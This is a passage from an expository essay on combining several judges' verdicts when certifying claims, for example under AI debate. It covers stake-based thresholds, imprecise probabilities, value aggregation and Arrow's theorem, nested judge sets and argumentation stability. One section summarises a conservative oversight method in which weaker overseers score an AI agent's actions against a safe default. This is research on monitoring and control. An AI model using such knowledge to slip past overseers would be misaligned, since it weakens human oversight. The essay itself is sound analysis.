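The threshold t can reflect the stakes. If certifying a false claim does harm L and certifying a true one brings a benefit G, certification pays on average when the probability that the claim is true is above

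L / (L + G).

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%. When the right judge's verdict is always correct, the total weight of the judges who uphold p is the probability that p is true.

The difficulty is where the weights come from. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, illustrates it with two urns of black and white balls. You have seen a million draws with replacement from one urn, half of them black, and you know nothing about the proportions in the other. A single probability of one half for each urn hides this difference, and under standard Bayesian decision theory you should then be indifferent between betting on one urn and betting on the other. Hill argues that the difference can reasonably affect a choice. He compares two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease according to their doctor. One patient's tests all support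 that figure, but the other's contradict one another, and it may be reasonable to hesitate longer before recommending invasive treatment for the second.

A 90% weight for "release" could likewise come from a thousand similar decisions or from a guess. The developer could use a range instead of a single figure. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a post that argues against precise probabilities, describes a rule called maximality, under which one option ranks above another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in a set. The post acknowledges that the set's exact boundaries are arbitrary but argues that a single distribution is even more arbitrary.

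Suppose the threshold is 90% and the judges who oppose release have a total weight somewhere between 5% and 20%. The weight in favour is then between 80% and 95%, so the developer can't certify "release" under every set of weights. Requiring certification under every set applies the sceptical standard to possible weights instead of individual judges, so a single judge with little weight no longer has a veto.

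Some methods compare how strongly the judges object. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weaker overseers score an AI agent's possible actions, including a safe default. Each overseer penalizes an action more the further its score is from the default's, and the method adds these penalties together. Several concerns together can therefore block a very useful action that one mild concern could not. The method becomes more cautious after harm and less cautious after safe actions, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a target. It needs a safe default and a way to observe harm afterwards, so it poorly suits decisions where a single failure would be disastrous.

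### Merging judges into one

A developer can merge the judges' values and let the merged judge decide, instead of collecting separate verdicts. Lisowski and colleagues use the example of a dispute over whether to ban diesel cars. The argument for a ban is based on the environment. One objection, based on fairness, is that artisans cannot afford new cars. A possible answer, also based on fairness, is to subsidise electric cars, but an economic objection is that there is no money for subsidies. Other arguments concern charging stations and putting health before the economy.

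Three experts rank four values differently. The Borda rule merges their rankings by giving each value three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last. Economy gets seven points, fairness five, environment four and infrastructure two. Lisowski and colleagues look for agreement about which attacks succeed, but the verdicts follow from the rankings.

| Judge | Ranking, highest first | Ban diesel cars? |
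|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | no |
| Expert 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | yes |
| Expert 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | yes |
| merged judge | economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | no |

Two of the three experts uphold the ban, but the merged judge rejects it. Expert 2 accepts that artisans can't afford new cars but puts the environment first. Expert 3 thinks subsidies would solve the problem and that fairness justifies the cost. The merged judge puts economy above fairness, as Expert 2 does, and fairness above the environment, as Expert 3 does. The lack of money then rules out subsidies, and the artisans' objection defeats the ban. A majority vote on each attack gives the same result.

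Expert 2 can reverse the verdict by misreporting her ranking as environment, economy, infrastructure, fairness. Economy then gets six points, environment five, fairness four and infrastructure three. The environment now ranks above fairness, so the merged judge upholds the ban, even though no expert has changed which of the two they rank higher.

No merging rule avoids every problem of this kind. Arrow's impossibility theorem, from voting theory, shows that with three or more values, a rule must always copy one person's ranking if it preserves any preference everyone shares and orders each pair of values only by how people rank those two. Lisowski and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that merge the judges' views on which attacks succeed, if the outcome has to match some ranking of the values.

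They also show that no fixed quota for accepting attacks can guarantee an outcome that matches a ranking. Suppose three arguments with different values attack one another in a circle, and each of three judges thinks that a different attack succeeds. Each attack has only one judge's support, so a majority vote removes all three. The merged judge then accepts all three arguments, which would require each value to rank above the next all the way round the circle. This merged judge is impossible too, even though every judge on the panel has a consistent ranking.

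A developer who only needs a verdict can avoid these problems by counting the experts' verdicts on the ban itself. Merging is more useful when people need a single set of reasons to follow, but those reasons may lead to a verdict that most of the judges reject.

### A larger set for higher stakes

Another option is to keep requiring unanimity but change who has to agree. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it plays a role in that decision. He represents confidence with nested sets of probability distributions, where a judgement that holds throughout a larger set deserves more confidence.

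Hill compares this to a scientific community with leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone in the field. The community holds a view with limited confidence if only the leading scientists are unanimous, and with high confidence if everyone is. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) uses the example of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. A 2021 climate assessment reported high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Under Hill's rule, a planner might rely on the 5°C limit for a cheap measure but not for an expensive sea wall.

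For debate, this gives nested sets of judges J₁ ⊆ J₂ ⊆ J₃, and the developer requires unanimity in a larger set when more is at stake. The software company might ask only its own reviewers about a new button, add outside security testers for a change to payments, and add people who together cover every ranking of the values before deleting customers' old records. A claim that passes at high stakes also passes at low stakes, and a stubborn judge outside J₁ cannot hold up routine work.

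The soundness argument still requires the right judge to be in the developer's set. If that judge is an outside tester, a false claim about the button may pass. The company accepts this risk because the mistake would do little harm. It also has to decide who belongs in the inner group, and senior experts are not always the most accurate. Anyone who wants a quick approval has a reason to describe a risky change as routine, so the company should decide in advance how to measure stakes.

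The company could also use these sets to handle objections. It could require every judge in the current set to uphold "the update is safe", but investigate an objection if any one of them upholds it. As the stakes rise, safety claims become harder to certify and the company investigates more objections. If every judge upholds either "safe" or "unsafe" but not both, then "safe" fails the strict standard exactly when "unsafe" meets the lax one, by the duality described earlier. Using both standards still helps, because a failed safety claim then comes with a specific objection to investigate.

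Using different sets of judges for the two purposes can create a conflict. If the company asks its own reviewers about safety but accepts objections from anyone, its reviewers may unanimously certify safety while an objection is still outstanding. The company then needs a rule about which takes priority, such as delaying any release until someone has investigated the objection.

### Which doubts to settle first

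When the judges disagree because facts are missing, the developer can look for those facts before choosing a compromise. The developer can use formal argumentation to tell which facts matter. This method uses the incomplete frameworks described earlier, in which each completion specifies exactly which arguments and attacks exist. In *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, Mailly and Rossit (2020) call a verdict on an argument stable if no permitted addition of new arguments can change it. The argument is then accepted in every completion or in none.

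If each completion represents a judge, a verdict is stable when the judges are unanimous for or against the argument. The credulous and sceptical standards then agree, and settling the remaining doubts would not change the verdict. Mailly and Rossit suggest, for example, that a negotiator who knows that no future argument can save their preferred offer should switch to another.

Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, study relevance to whether a given set of arguments forms an extension. Adding or removing an uncertain argument or attack is relevant if, in some situation where everything else is settled, it changes whether the set is an extension. It is strongly relevant if every way of reaching a stable result of the desired kind requires it. They prove that the result is stable exactly when no uncertain argument or attack is relevant,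 so an unstable verdict leaves at least one relevant question open.

A version of the software example shows the difference. The company has four open questions about its update:

- Does the licence forbid the release? If so, nothing can justify it.
- Can the update damage old files? If so, the release is justified only if a backup can restore them.
- Does the backup work?
- Is the installer slow? This doesn't affect the verdict, because installation will run overnight.

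| Open question | Relevant? | Must the company settle it to certify "release"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the licence forbid the release? | yes | yes |
| Can the update damage old files? | yes | no, if the backup works |
| Does the backup work? | yes | no, if the update can't damage files |
| Is the installer slow? | no | no |

Suppose it costs $500 to check the licence, $1,000 to test the backup and $20,000 to test the update on old files. The company should check the licence first, because it cannot certify the release without that check, and a ban would settle the verdict. If the licence allows the release and the backup works, the verdict is stable after $1,500 of checks, and the company can skip the $20,000 test. It can also explain the verdict with these two findings. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) similarly suggests explaining a stable verdict with a minimal stable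 specification, which leaves out unnecessary details.

The company may be able to rule out "release" without settling every question it would have to settle to certify it. If the update damages old files and the backup fails, the company can reject the release without checking the licence.

Finding the relevant questions can be hard in a large dispute. A computer can test relevance for a given set of arguments in polynomial time under most of the kinds of extension that Xiong and Zhang consider. For a single argument, which is closer to a verdict in a debate, they cite earlier results showing that the test is NP-complete with the grounded extension and often harder with other kinds.

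Stability also depends on the list of arguments that could appear later, which Mailly and Rossit assume is fixed. If the company left peak traffic off its list, a verdict may seem stable until Bob raises that argument. Facts may not settle a disagreement about values, although they sometimes make it irrelevant. When the update passed its reliability tests, for example, the company's six judges all came to uphold "release" without changing their priorities.
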